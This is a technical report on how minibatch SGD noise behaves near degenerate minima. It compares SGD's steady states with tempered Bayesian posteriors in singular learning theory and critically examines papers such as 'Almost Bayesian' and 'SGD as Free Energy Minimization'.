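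The stationary distribution of these weights can still be nearly Gaussian. After many appearances, each weight is a running average over roughly the last 1/T targets. If T is small, the central limit theorem applies to that average, however rare the word is. Rarity only slows the process. With η = 0.1 and batches of 100 words, a word with frequency 1 in 100,000 takes about a million steps to appear 1/T times.

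| Source of the heavy tail | Gradient variance at fixed w | Stationary distribution in a quadratic bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Stable noise | Infinite | Stable law with infinite variance |
| Multiplicative noise | Finite | Power law, with an exponent that depends on η and S |
| Rare words | Finite | Nearly Gaussian at small T, but very slow to reach |

More than one of these could operate in the same network. Varying the batch size with the weights held fixed would help separate them. Making batches 100 times larger would reduce the gradient noise for each weight by a factor of 10 if the variance is finite, but by a factor of only about 2.2 under a stable law with α = 1.2.

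## Degenerate minima: when noise pulls weights toward singular points and when they stick

The loss has no slope along a flat direction, so only noise can move the weights. Isotropic noise is equally strong everywhere, but minibatch noise often fades where the curvature does, and then the weights stop moving. This difference matters for singular learning theory. Levine states that among weights that fit the truth exactly, the posterior share of the neighbourhoods with the smallest λ grows with n. Isotropic noise tends to carry weights toward these neighbourhoods. Minibatch noise sometimes does the same, but much more slowly, and sometimes leaves the weights where they first reached a minimum.

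### Drift along a valley

Take the loss L = ½a(w₁)w₂². Every point with w₂ = 0 is a minimum, and a(w₁) is the curvature across this valley. The weight w₂ fluctuates quickly around zero while w₁ moves slowly. The slope in w₁ is ½a′(w₁)w₂², so fluctuations in w₂ push w₁ toward places where the valley is flatter. The strength of the push depends on the noise:

| Noise | Average of w₂² | Average drift of w₁ | Random motion along the valley |
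|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, C = cI | Tc/(2a) | −(Tc/4)(log a)′ | Yes |
| Proportional to the Hessian, C = cA | Tc/2 | −(Tc/4)a′ | No |

With isotropic noise, the stationary density along the valley is proportional to 1/√a, the width of the valley under a Gibbs distribution. With noise proportional to the Hessian, w₁ moves to the flattest point it can reach.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, prove a general version of both results. They assume the minima form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has constant rank, and they follow SGD for a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Isotropic noise produces Brownian motion on the surface plus a drift that lowers the logarithm of the product of the nonzero curvatures. (Their corollary gives twice the drift stated here, but their general formula gives the smaller value, which agrees with the Gibbs distribution.)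 The Hessian case arises when a model that could fit the original labels perfectly is trained with label noise, a fresh random error added to the labels at each step. The weights then follow a deterministic flow that lowers the sum of the curvatures.

The two-layer model in the previous section, where noisy labels drive |u| and |w| together, behaves this way. *Learning the identity* (2026) points out that the model's drift ends where the expected squared gradient is smallest.

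The drift can greatly affect what a model learns. Li, Wang and Arora study linear regression in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, and only r of the d true coefficients are nonzero. With label noise, SGD recovers the coefficients from about r log d examples, while gradient descent that starts from very large weights needs a number of examples proportional to d.

Without label noise, a network that fits all its data has no such drift. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) shows the difference by starting networks at weights with 100% training accuracy but poor test accuracy, where ordinary minibatch SGD would stay. With a fifth of the labels flipped at random, SGD left both starting points. From the worse one, test accuracy rose from 48% to within one percentage point of a normally trained network's.

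None of this shows a preference for small λ. If the Hessian has constant rank M on the surface, then λ = M/2 at every point on it. λ drops where the rank changes, and the theorem excludes those points. They still matter in the sparse regression example, because the flow comes to rest only where some weights are zero, at the edge of the region the theorem covers, so Li, Wang and Arora needed a separate argument to show where the flow ends.

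### Isotropic noise near a singular point

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, allows the rank to change but keeps the noise isotropic. Let τ be the temperature of the Gibbs distribution, and measure time as s = τt, so that the noise keeps the same strength as τ goes to zero. The diffusion becomes

dw = −(1/τ)∇L ds + √2 dW.

At low temperature the weights stay close to the minima and move mainly along them. Larsson's main example is L = w₁^(2k₁)w₂^(2k₂), whose minima are the two coordinate axes.

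Take k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, so L = w₁⁴w₂². As the first section showed for the same loss with the weights swapped, λ is 1/2 on the w₁-axis away from the origin and 1/4 on the w₂-axis.

Start on the w₁-axis, at w₁ = 1. The fast variable is w₂. While w₁ has hardly moved, w₂ settles into a Gaussian with variance τ/(2w₁⁴). The slow variable w₁ has drift −(1/τ)4w₁³w₂², and putting in the average of w₂² gives

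dw₁ = −(2/w₁) ds + √2 dW₁.

The temperature has cancelled, leaving a Bessel process, a random motion whose drift is inversely proportional to its distance from the origin. When its dimension δ is a positive whole number, the process is the distance of a δ-dimensional Brownian particle from its starting point. The formula also makes sense for other δ, and here δ = 1 − k₁/k₂ = −1. The inward pull grows without bound near the origin, and w₁ reaches zero after an average time of s = 1/2. With τ = 0.0005 and η = 0.1, as in the isotropic example at the start of the report, that is about 10,000 steps.

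On the w₂-axis, w₁ is the fast variable. Averaging over it gives w₂ a drift of −1/(2w₂), which makes w₂ a Bessel process of dimension 1/2. This process keeps returning to the origin and always leaves it, but in the limit it never leaves the w₂-axis. The weights have moved from minima with λ = 1/2 to minima with λ = 1/4.

The pull comes from volume. At w₁, the valley around the w₁-axis has a width proportional to √τ/w₁², so it widens near the origin. The valley around the w₂-axis has a width proportional to τ^(1/4)/√|w₂|, which is much larger at low temperature. The ratio of the two widths grows slowly as τ falls, in proportion to τ^(-1/4). At distances between 0.5 and 1 from the origin, the valley around the w₂-axis has four times the Gibbs probability of the valley around the w₁-axis at τ = 0.0005, and nine times at τ = 0.00002, the temperature of an ordinary posterior with 50,000 examples.

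If k₁ = k₂, both axes have the same λ and both Bessel processes have dimension zero. The weights then reach the origin, where the multiplicity m is 2 instead of 1, and stay there.

Larsson's theorem extends this picture to any nonnegative real-analytic loss. It groups the minima into strata, each a set of points with the same λ and m. A stratum is deeper if λ is smaller, or if λ is the same and m is larger. The theorem concerns the Dirichlet form, the integral of |∇f|² exp(−L/τ) for smooth test functions f, which determines the diffusion. Multiplied by τ^(−λ)(log 1/τ)^(1−m), this integral converges on each stratum to one that describes a random motion within the stratum. Inside the region under study, this motion can leave its stratum only by hitting a deeper one. This suggests that a run descends from stratum to stratum and stops in the deepest one it can reach by moving continuously through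 minima. If a barrier separates the run from the minima with the smallest λ, it can end at minima with a larger λ.

Two steps in this argument are unproved. Larsson shows that the Dirichlet forms converge, but not that the diffusion converges weakly to the limiting motion. The paper also does not prove that the motions on different strata join into one process, although the w₁⁴w₂² example suggests how they would. The method depends on the diffusion being reversible, so it does not immediately extend to noise proportional to the Hessian, which Larsson singles out as being of particular interest. It also needs an analytic loss, which rules out ReLU networks. Its strata are those of the training loss at a fixed n, whereas Watanabe's theorems use the population loss.

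### Why minibatch noise lets weights stick

If the model is correct, the covariance C of the per-example gradients equals the Hessian A at weights that reproduce the true data distribution. If v is a direction of zero curvature there, then vᵀCv = vᵀAv = 0. The gradient of almost every example therefore has no component along v, so no choice of batch moves the weights in that direction.

The simplest model with this property predicts y by Q(w)x, where Q = w^k. Let x be standard normal, and let the labels be pure noise of variance 1, so that the correct value of Q is zero. With half the squared error as the loss, L = ½w^(2k) up to a constant, and λ = 1/(2k). The gradient for one example is Q′x(Qx − y), whose variance is Q′²(1 + 2Q²). Near the minimum C ≈ Q′², and the one-dimensional formula from the previous section gives

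p(w) ∝ |w|^(−2(k−1)) exp(−w²/(kT)).

For k = 1 this is the Gibbs distribution. For k = 2 or more, the area under the curve near w = 0 is infinite, so the formula gives no probability distribution, and the weights collapse onto the minimum instead. Every example's gradient vanishes at w = 0, so a point mass there is also stationary for the discrete algorithm. A tempered posterior with a flat prior, by contrast, is proportional to exp(−nβw^(2k)/2), which always has some width.

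The collapse has a different speed for each k. For k = 2 the diffusion is dw = −2w³dt + 2√T w dW, and taking logarithms gives

d log|w| = −(2w² + 2T) dt + 2√T dW.

Once w² is well below T, the typical distance from zero shrinks like e^(−2Tt) because the noise weakens as w approaches zero.

For k = 3, look at u = 1/w for positive w. It satisfies

du = (9T/u + 3/u³) dt − 3√T dW.

For large u the last drift term is negligible, and u is again a Bessel process, this time of dimension 3. A Brownian particle in three dimensions escapes to infinity, with its distance from the origin growing like √t, so w goes to zero like 1/√t. In this case noise pushes u outward, and w gets stuck near zero because u never comes back.

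These results describe long-run behavior, which takes many steps to reach at ordinary settings. With η = 0.01 and S = 20, T is 0.0005. Starting from w = 1, plain gradient descent dominates until w falls to about 0.02 for k = 2, which takes about 50,000 steps, or about 0.04 for k = 3, which takes about 3.7 million. In shorter runs, the weights appear stuck mainly because the gradient and the noise are both small.

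Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, find the same effect around sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once it enters. In one dimension, with such a point at w = 0, they define a rate of attraction, which in this report's notation is L″(0) + (T/4)C″(0). If the rate is positive, runs that start close enough to zero tend to stay close. The rate is 2T for k = 2. It is zero for k = 3, where the outcome depends on higher derivatives.

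The rate can be positive even if the curvature is negative. Suppose the labels in the k = 2 model do depend on x, with a small slope b > 0. The loss is then ½(w² − b)², which has a local maximum at w = 0, and the rate is approximately 2T − 2b. If T exceeds b, SGD collapses onto the maximum and never learns the relation. This is the threshold at which the two-layer model of the previous section stopped learning. A posterior would not concentrate there, since it puts the least probability near a local maximum of the loss.

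The same formula shows that this kind of degeneracy is exact only in the population loss, which is a weakness of the example. In a training set of 10,000 examples with random labels, x and y have a chance correlation of about 0.01, which acts as b and is 20 times larger than T. If the correlation is positive, the training loss has ordinary quadratic minima near w = ±0.1, and under SGD the distance of w from zero grows by a factor of e about every 5,000 steps. If it is negative, w = 0 becomes a quadratic minimum. Flat directions due to a symmetry, such as rescaling a ReLU unit, however, exist on any dataset.

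### Four toy landscapes

Corlouer simulated SGD on four such losses. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the claim that SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, can get stuck along a degenerate direction. The simulated model was again Q(w)x, with standard normal inputs and pure-noise labels, and Q was a polynomial in one or two weights. Corlouer writes the losses as Q², without the factor of one half, and the posterior figures below are calculated for that form with a flat prior.

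| Loss | λ at the minima compared | What SGD did | Posterior at n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + 1.8)²(w − 1.8)⁴ | 1/2 on the left, 1/4 on the right | Nearly all runs ended on the right | 59 to 1 for the right |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/3 at the origin | Runs crept toward the origin | 85% has \|w₂\| < 0.5 |
| (w − 1)⁶(w + 1)⁴ | 1/6 on the right, 1/4 on the left | No run crossed from left to right | 3.7 to 1 for the right |
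| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line and at the origin | Runs stayed where they met the line | 65% has \|w₂\| < 0.5 |

(For the two-dimensional losses, the posterior percentages count only weights with |w₂| below 1, so an even spread would give 50%.)

Corlouer started 10,000 runs uniformly between the two minima of the first loss and trained them for 500 steps with η = 0.01, S = 20 and 10,000 examples. The share of runs at the sharp minimum fell exponentially. This agrees with the posterior, but the cause was probably the step size, with λ playing no direct part. The curvature a at the sharp minimum is 336, so ηa = 3.4, well above the stability limit of 2. Corlouer found that runs escaped only when η exceeded about 0.007 and the minima were more than about 1.6 from zero. The stability limit predicts thresholds of 0.006 for η and, at η = 0.01, 1.58 for the distance. Corlouer also found that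 batch size had little effect, which fits instability better than noise. If the simulations used half the squared error, as one of the definitions states, then ηa is 1.7 and the minimum is just stable, but a full-gradient step from 0.5 to its left still lands beyond the barrier, so the step size can still remove runs.

**The valley with a sharp side.** In the second loss, the line w₁ = 0 has positive curvature across it except at the origin. Corlouer ran 1,000 copies for 5,000 steps. They zigzagged across the line and moved toward the origin without reaching it. Here minibatch noise does pull the weights toward smaller λ, and the valley calculation gives the speed. With half the squared error, the curvature across the line is w₂⁴ and the noise is proportional to it, so

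dw₂/dt = −T w₂³.

Isotropic noise with c = 1 gives an average drift of −T/w₂ instead. This pull strengthens as w₂ nears the origin, while the pull from minibatch noise weakens. With η = 0.01 and S = 20, minibatch noise takes 300,000 steps to bring w₂ from 1 to 0.5 and nearly 10 million to bring it to 0.1. Isotropic noise takes 150,000 steps on average to bring it to 0.5 and about 200,000 to bring it close to the origin.

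At these settings, w₂ drifts little from 1 in 5,000 steps. The movement in Corlouer's runs may have come from starting points farther out, where the pull is stronger, or from momentum, which Corlouer used for the plotted trajectories. A typical momentum setting multiplies each gradient's total effect by ten, as a tenfold increase in η would. Since the drift per step is proportional to η², the drift becomes a hundred times faster.

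No run crossed from the left minimum of the third loss to the more degenerate right one, whereas Corlouer notes that the posterior eventually concentrates entirely on the right. The loss is approximately 16(w − 1)⁶ near w = 1 and 64(w + 1)⁴ near w = −1. Integrating exp(−nL) around each minimum gives posterior odds of about 1.8·n^(1/12) in favour of the right. At n = 5,000 the odds are 3.7, which leaves a fifth of the probability on the left, and reducing that to a tenth would take about 200 million examples. If the runs start uniformly between the minima, 60% begin on the right side of the barrier, so SGD would end at the right minimum in about 60% of runs, while the posterior at n = 5,000 puts 79% of its probability there.

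The experiment also can't distinguish minibatch noise from isotropic noise. The barrier is 1.2 high, thousands of times larger than a temperature of T/2 = 0.00025, so Langevin dynamics would not have crossed it either.

The fourth loss, a valley with a flat bottom, is the clearest case of sticking. In Corlouer's 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, with η = 0.01 and S = 20, the distance from the origin stayed constant after the runs reached the line w₁ = 0. No barrier separates this line from the origin, but the loss near the line is approximately w₂⁴w₁⁴, so the curvature and the noise both vanish on the line. For this approximate loss, gradient flow leaves w₁² − w₂² unchanged, so a run that starts at (0.1, 1) ends at w₂ = 0.995. Noise slowly shrinks the difference between w₁² and w₂², as in the law of balance, but at a rate proportional to w₁²w₂², which falls to zero as w₁ does.

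The origin and the rest of the line have the same λ, 1/4, and differ only in multiplicity m, which is 2 at the origin and 1 elsewhere. The posterior density along the line is proportional to 1/|w₂| until quite close to the origin, so probability concentrates at the origin only logarithmically in n. Getting 90% of it within |w₂| < 0.5 would take about 10²¹ examples, compared with about 46,000 for the second loss. SGD does fail to follow the posterior here, but it misses only a very slow effect of m. Isotropic noise would eventually carry the weights to the origin, since this is Larsson's case of k₁ = k₂.

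In all four models every minimum computes the same function, Q = 0, so the differences between SGD and the posterior do not affect predictions at the minimum. They would matter in a network whose degenerate minima generalize differently.

### Collapse in larger models

Corlouer and colleagues study deep linear networks, which are a step closer to practice. They track how strongly the network has learned each singular direction of a target matrix. They assume that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target, so each strength follows its own one-dimensional equation. Without label noise, the stationary density can't be normalized, and the strength collapses onto the correct value, which gradient flow would also reach. With label noise, the strength is approximately Gaussian, with variance proportional to T.

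Their experiments agree. The trained networks' values for the strongest direction formed a narrow peak at the target's value of 1, and label noise of variance 0.1 widened the peak. Without label noise, a simulation of the diffusion gave a wider peak than SGD, but the simulated peak narrowed with finer time steps, so the authors attribute the extra width to discretization. The Gaussian describes only the product of the weight matrices. Many different weights give the same product, and the result doesn't determine which of them SGD reaches. The authors suspect that even with label noise the distribution becomes a point mass in the very long run.

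When a model can fit its data exactly, SGD has no unique stationary distribution to compare with a posterior. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) notes that for linear regression, any distribution over the perfect solutions is stationary, but the stationary distribution is unique if the labels are noisy and no weights can fit them exactly. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) proves that adding Gaussian noise at each step also makes the stationary distribution unique, and that the weights then converge to it.

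The best evidence of collapse in nonlinear networks comes from Chen and colleagues. They consider two kinds of sets in weight space that trap SGD. In the first, all the weights into and out of a unit are zero and its activation function is zero at zero, so its gradients vanish and the weights stay at zero. In the second, two units in the same layer have identical weights, so they receive identical gradients and stay identical. In both cases the network acts like a smaller one, and the surplus weights create the kind of degeneracy that singular learning theory studies.

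They trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with the smooth activation GELU in place of ReLU. After 100,000 steps or more, several layers contained large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units. Keeping the learning rate at 0.1 for longer before dropping it to 0.01 had the same effect. It also improved test accuracy after the drop, even though training loss and test accuracy had levelled off long before.

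Minibatch noise can therefore favour simpler and more degenerate networks, as a posterior does. But a posterior weighs volume against loss, while this mechanism depends on how the noise fades near the trapping set, and it can trap the weights even where the loss is higher. Changing the batch size had complicated effects in these experiments, which a theory based only on T = η/S doesn't explain. Corlouer and colleagues also cite Wang and Jacot's result that, in deep linear networks, SGD's noise can't take the weights from a low-rank solution back to a higher-rank one, whereas Langevin noise can.

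### λ as a threshold for collapse

One simple noise model connects λ directly to sticking. Suppose that a model can fit its data perfectly, so the lowest loss is zero, and that the noise is isotropic with a variance proportional to the loss:

C = 2κL·I.

Setting the probability current to zero gives κTL∇p = −(1 + κT)p∇L, and hence

p(w) ∝ L(w)^(−1−1/(κT)).

Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II*, derives this power law. The density is infinite at every minimum, and whether it can be normalized near one depends on how much volume has low loss. Because λ sets how fast that volume shrinks, the integral of L^(−q) near the minimum is finite only if λ > q. (This is an equivalent definition of λ, as the largest power of 1/L that is still on the edge of being integrable.) The condition for a density is therefore

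λ > 1 + 1/(κT).

Wojtowytsch proves this result for surfaces of minima where the loss has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to the surface. In that case, λ is half the number of independent perpendicular directions. The volume argument extends the result to degenerate minima.

If λ is 1 or less, no learning rate satisfies the condition. At κT = 0.001, λ would have to exceed 1,001. When the condition fails, any stationary distribution near the minimum must be concentrated entirely on the minima themselves.

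A round quadratic bowl shows why. Let L = ½r² in d dimensions, where r is the distance from the minimum. Then log r has an average drift of

−1 + (κT/2)(d − 2).

The −1 is the pull of the gradient. The other term is positive when d > 2, because in many dimensions most random kicks point sideways and increase the distance from the centre. The drift is outward exactly when d/2 > 1 + 1/(κT), where d/2 is the value of λ for this bowl.

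So under this noise a small λ makes a minimum stickier. If T rises, minima with large λ are the first to stop trapping the weights, and a run could then move to one with small λ. A posterior also favours small λ, but it does so because more parameter volume lies near such minima, whereas here the weights stay because the noise is too weak to get them out. Below the threshold, where a run ends depends on where it started.

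Just above the threshold, the distribution concentrates on the minima, with more probability where the curvature is low. This measure of flatness is the same as that of a Gibbs distribution at low temperature, although Wojtowytsch concludes that they differ. Rescaling each direction perpendicular to the surface of minima by the square root of its curvature turns the loss into ½r² and leaves a factor of one over the square root of the product of the curvatures, as in the Gibbs case.

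This is a derivation for an invented kind of noise, and minibatch noise in networks is far from isotropic. It comes close in one real model, linear regression with d standard normal inputs, no label noise and fresh data at each step. If e is the error in the weights and the loss is half the squared error, then L = ½|e|² and

C = 2L·I + eeᵀ,

which is the assumed form with κ = 1 plus one extra term along e. The drift of log|e| is −1 + (T/2)(d − 3). With 1,000 inputs, SGD converges to the exact solution if T is below about 0.002. Above that value the weights run off to infinity, because a quadratic loss doesn't grow fast enough to hold them, so at no learning rate does this model have a stationary distribution with a density.

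## Can one temperature describe SGD's steady state?

In a quadratic bowl, a Gibbs distribution gives every direction the same average excess loss, τ/2, so twice the average excess loss in a direction measures its temperature. For SGD with constant noise, the temperature along Hessian axis i is TCᵢᵢ/2. With isotropic noise, every direction has the same temperature, τ = Tc/2, but in the two-weight example with A = C = diag(100, 1), the temperature is 50T in the sharp direction and 0.5T in the flat one. Zhang, Yang and Tu measured layers in which the noise grew roughly as the curvature to the power 1.5. In such a layer, two directions whose curvatures differ by a factor of 100 would differ in temperature by a factor of 1,000.

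Several recent papers argue that a single temperature still describes quantities coarser than individual directions, such as the average loss or the share of runs that end in each region.

### A temperature set by the learning coefficient

*Almost Bayesian*, by Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker, claims that late in training, SGD's local steady state is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on the local learning coefficient (LLC).

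Their argument starts from how far the weights travel. The distance R between a Brownian particle and its starting point grows as the square root of time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that in small networks this distance grew faster than that early in training and more slowly later. They describe the slow phase, called subdiffusion, by a power law,

R(t) ∝ t^(1/d_walk), with d_walk > 2,

where d_walk is the walk dimension. To model it, they replace the time derivative in the Fokker–Planck equation with a fractional derivative of order α, between 0 and 1. This is a weighted sum of all past rates of change, in which the rate at time s counts in proportion to (t − s)^(−α), so the process has a slowly fading memory. The new equation is

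(fractional derivative of p) = ∇·(D∇p + γp∇L),

where D is a diffusion coefficient and γ is the strength of the downhill drift. (The paper prints the drift with a minus sign, but its solution is the one for downhill drift.)

The Alexander–Orbach relation, from the physics of porous materials, connects D to the LLC. If the volume within a distance R of a point grows as R^(d_f), then a diffusing particle that has spread over a distance t^(1/d_walk) has visited a volume of about t^(d_f/d_walk). The spectral dimension d_s is defined so that this visited volume grows as t^(d_s/2). Equating the exponents gives d_walk = 2d_f/d_s. Hennick and De Baerdemacker replace d_f with the LLC λ, treating the low-loss weights as the pores.

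A diffusion coefficient is a squared distance divided by the time needed to cover it. Covering a distance ξ takes a time of about ξ^(d_walk), so at the length scale ξ

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

In a steady state p stops changing, the fractional derivative is zero, and α drops out. If D is constant throughout a region, setting the current to zero gives

p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D).

With a flat prior, this is a tempered posterior with β = γ/(nD). Hennick and De Baerdemacker say this explains the link between SGD and Bayesian sampling that Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues observed in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021). However, that study compared the functions networks learn, not their weights.

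The last step repeats the isotropic benchmark, which works for any scalar D. The formula for D is new, as is the accompanying claim that λ affects the temperature.

### What the displacement data can test

Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured λ and d_s in small language models trained to convergence on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and in image classifiers they fine-tuned on a reduced version of ImageNet. The last column of the table gives D from their formula with ξ = 0.5, the value they use in a later experiment.

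| Network | λ | d_s | Exponent of R(t) | D at ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| ResNet18 | 72.05 | 0.57 | 0.004 | about 10⁷⁵ |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 | about 10⁷¹ |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.001 | above 10⁶⁰⁰ |

The power law fits the displacement well, with r² of at least 0.98 in every case. But these fits provide little evidence about λ. The paper measures the slope of log R against log t and sets d_s equal to 2λ times that slope, so the ratio 2λ/d_s in the formula for D is just one over the slope, and λ cancels. The LLC can affect the temperature only if d_s stays the same from one region to another, which these measurements don't establish.

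The same definition weakens another of the paper's tests. Hennick and De Baerdemacker predict that d_s is at most λ, and their experiments agree. But because d_s is defined as 2λ times the slope, this tests only whether the slope is at most 1/2, meaning that the weights spread no faster than a Brownian particle.

Slow spreading can also occur without memory or porous geometry. In a quadratic bowl, SGD's displacement first grows like √t and then levels off at the width of the stationary distribution. When curvature differs between directions, they level off at different times, and the total displacement can look like a power law with an exponent below 1/2. An exponent of 0.004 is even harder to interpret, because it means that R grows by about 3% as t goes from 1 to 2,000, and many slowly rising curves would fit that equally well.

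The last column shows how strongly D depends on ξ. At ξ = 0.5, the formula gives ResNet18 a temperature so high that the loss would have no influence on its weights. At ξ = 2, D would be the reciprocal, about 10^(−75), and the weights would sit exactly at a minimum. At ξ = 1, every network has D = 1. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say the formula is a scaling law, not an exact relation, but a posterior at a specified temperature needs a numerical value for D.

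The variation also occurs within a single architecture. They trained 50 networks of 110,912 weights on MNIST, with the same architecture, learning rate and batch size but different random starting points. The LLC was similar across runs, between 18.4 and 23.8, but d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. Among the runs with positive d_s, D at ξ = 0.5 would range from about 2 to more than 10²⁰⁰.

For ordinary diffusion, d_walk = 2, so the formula gives D = 1 at every scale, whatever the learning rate η and batch size S. In the isotropic benchmark, however, the temperature is proportional to T = η/S. The formula lacks this dependence because it takes the time to cross a distance ξ to be proportional to ξ^(d_walk) and omits the constant of proportionality, where η and S would enter.

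Replacing d_f with λ is also questionable. The mass dimension d_f describes how volume grows with distance, while λ describes how volume shrinks as the permitted excess loss falls. In a round quadratic bowl with d weights, d_f is d and λ is d/2. On a flat loss, the volume doesn't shrink, so λ = 0 and the relation gives d_walk = 0. But a Brownian particle there has d_walk = 2.

### Two assumptions behind the Gibbs form

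The result requires a steady state, which the experiments were probably too short to reach. The language models trained for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of η = 0.00001. Even in a direction of curvature a = 50, typical of the sharpest directions in the transformer that Ignashin and colleagues studied, SGD would need about 1/(ηa) = 2,000 steps to lose its dependence on the starting point. The displacement was also still growing as a power of time, a sign that the weights had not yet settled into a bounded region.

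The result also needs D to be a single number, although SGD's noise has a covariance matrix. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the matrix is proportional to TA. They then prove that for a small enough learning rate or a large enough batch, some multiple of the identity lies within any chosen distance of it. But this holds because both matrices shrink to zero. Relative to the size of the matrix, the error doesn't shrink. The proof chooses the largest eigenvalue as the multiple, and for the MNIST network with 110,912 weights, the error is then about 333 times the size of the matrix it approximates. (The language-model experiments used batches of 16, which is hardly the large-batch regime of the theory.)

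When the noise is proportional to A, SGD's distribution in a quadratic bowl is spherical, and lowering T doesn't bring its shape any closer to that of a Gibbs distribution.

Another theorem in the paper, which doesn't use ξ, shows that the average time to cross a region is proportional to the volume of low-loss weights inside it, so the weights stay longer in regions with small λ. The trapping in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* has a different cause. It comes from noise that fades along the flat directions, whereas the theorem assumes isotropic noise there.

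### The moons experiment

Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD directly with a posterior. They trained 500 copies of a small ReLU network, each with two hidden layers of 64 units and different random initial weights, on 512 points from the moons dataset, which consists of two interleaved half-circles. They used SGD with η = 0.01 and batches of 128 for 200 passes through the data, or about 800 steps, and discarded runs that did not converge. They then clustered the solutions and compared the share of SGD solutions in each cluster with the share of SGLD samples, which stood in for the posterior.

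SGD favoured one cluster more than SGLD did. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, SGD's cluster shares almost matched SGLD's, with a KL divergence of 0.009 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure based on KL) of 0.003.

This is a close match, but Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by its effect on the divergence between the observed SGD distribution and the theoretical one. For a given d_walk above 2, adjusting ξ can produce any positive D, so fitting ξ amounts to fitting the temperature. A fitted temperature can closely match a target made up of only a few cluster shares. For example, if there were two clusters and SGD split 80 to 20 while the posterior split 65 to 35, raising the SGD shares to the power 0.45 and renormalizing would match the posterior almost exactly, whatever the shape of the loss.

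Tempering the clusters' shares is also wrong, because the theory raises the density to a power at each w, and a cluster's share is the integral of that density. Suppose that two one-dimensional minima have the same loss and curvatures of 1 and 4. A Gibbs distribution splits its probability between them 2 to 1 at every temperature, because the first basin is always twice as wide, but raising those shares to a power would change the ratio.

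The reference also depended on SGD. The SGLD chains started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest LLC. Each chain produced 1,000 samples, ten steps apart, at a learning rate of 0.00001. Chains this short are unlikely to have moved between clusters, so each cluster's share of the samples may largely reflect which SGD solutions the chains started from.

The steady state exp(−γL/D) also requires D to be constant. The LLCs of the SGD solutions varied, so the clusters may have different values of λ and, by the paper's formula, different temperatures. If they do, no single D gives the steady state across clusters. For example, two minima of equal loss might be separated by a barrier of height 0.1, with D/γ equal to 0.01 on one side and 0.012 on the other. With zero current, log p rises from the top of the barrier to the minimum by 0.1/0.01 = 10 on the colder side and by 0.1/0.012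 ≈ 8.3 on the warmer side. The density is therefore about 5.3 times higher at the colder minimum, and this ratio depends on the height of the barrier. A tempered posterior with a flat prior would give the two minima the same density.

Even the direction of the LLC's effect on temperature is uncertain. Hennick and De Baerdemacker write that a smaller LLC gives a larger diffusion coefficient D, but for a fixed d_s this is true only if ξ is greater than 1. At ξ = 0.5, a smaller LLC gives a smaller D and a colder region. Subdiffusion at ξ = 0.5 also makes D larger than 1, so with γ = 1 and 512 examples, β would be below 1/512. SGD's distribution should then be far more spread out than the posterior, but Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe it as more concentrated.

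Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge several limits. They assume an approximate steady state and leave the time needed to reach it for future work. They accept that label noise could sustain a probability current. They also show that no stationary distribution exists in an unbounded weight space if the displacement has even a small component that grows in proportion to time. With small batches, some of their networks made sudden large jumps, which the equation doesn't describe. A single Adam run can have more than one spectral dimension. The conference abstract of *Almost Bayesian* accordingly limits the claim to plain SGD and to a local steady state "if it exists".

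### Temperature as the slope of loss against entropy

A temperature can also come from measurements of the steady state, with no model of the noise. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, take this route. Let U be the average training loss in the steady state and H the entropy of the weights, the average of −log p. The free energy at temperature τ is

F = U − τH.

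Only the Gibbs distribution minimizes F, and the value of F for any other distribution exceeds the minimum by τ times that distribution's KL divergence to the Gibbs distribution. This follows from the identity behind Chaudhari and Soatto's variational result, with L in place of Φ. Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose that SGD also minimizes F, at a temperature that rises with the learning rate.

They trained a four-layer convolutional network (ConvNet) on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps with batches of 128, at 28 learning rates between 0.00001 and 1. The network's output did not depend on the length of its weight vector, and they rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step so that the effective step size stayed fixed. A narrow version with 8 channels could not fit all the training images, which makes it underparameterized. An overparameterized version with 64 channels could. For each learning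 rate they measured U and estimated H, and then defined the temperature as the slope

τ = dU/dH

along the curve that the steady states trace out as η changes.

In the underparameterized network, loss, entropy and temperature all rose with the learning rate η, the temperature roughly as a power of η. The overparameterized network behaved similarly at moderate rates, but at low rates its loss and entropy kept falling until the end of the run. For these runs, Sadrtdinov and colleagues computed the temperature from the changes in loss and entropy over training time and found that it decayed towards zero. Experiments with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

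They attribute the difference to the noise, which vanishes at the minimum only if some weights fit every example. A toy problem on a sphere shows both cases. Each example has zero loss on one great circle. With two examples, the circles cross, and SGD converges to a crossing point, with its loss falling to 10⁻¹⁶. With three, the circles generally have no common point, so SGD keeps fluctuating around the minimum.

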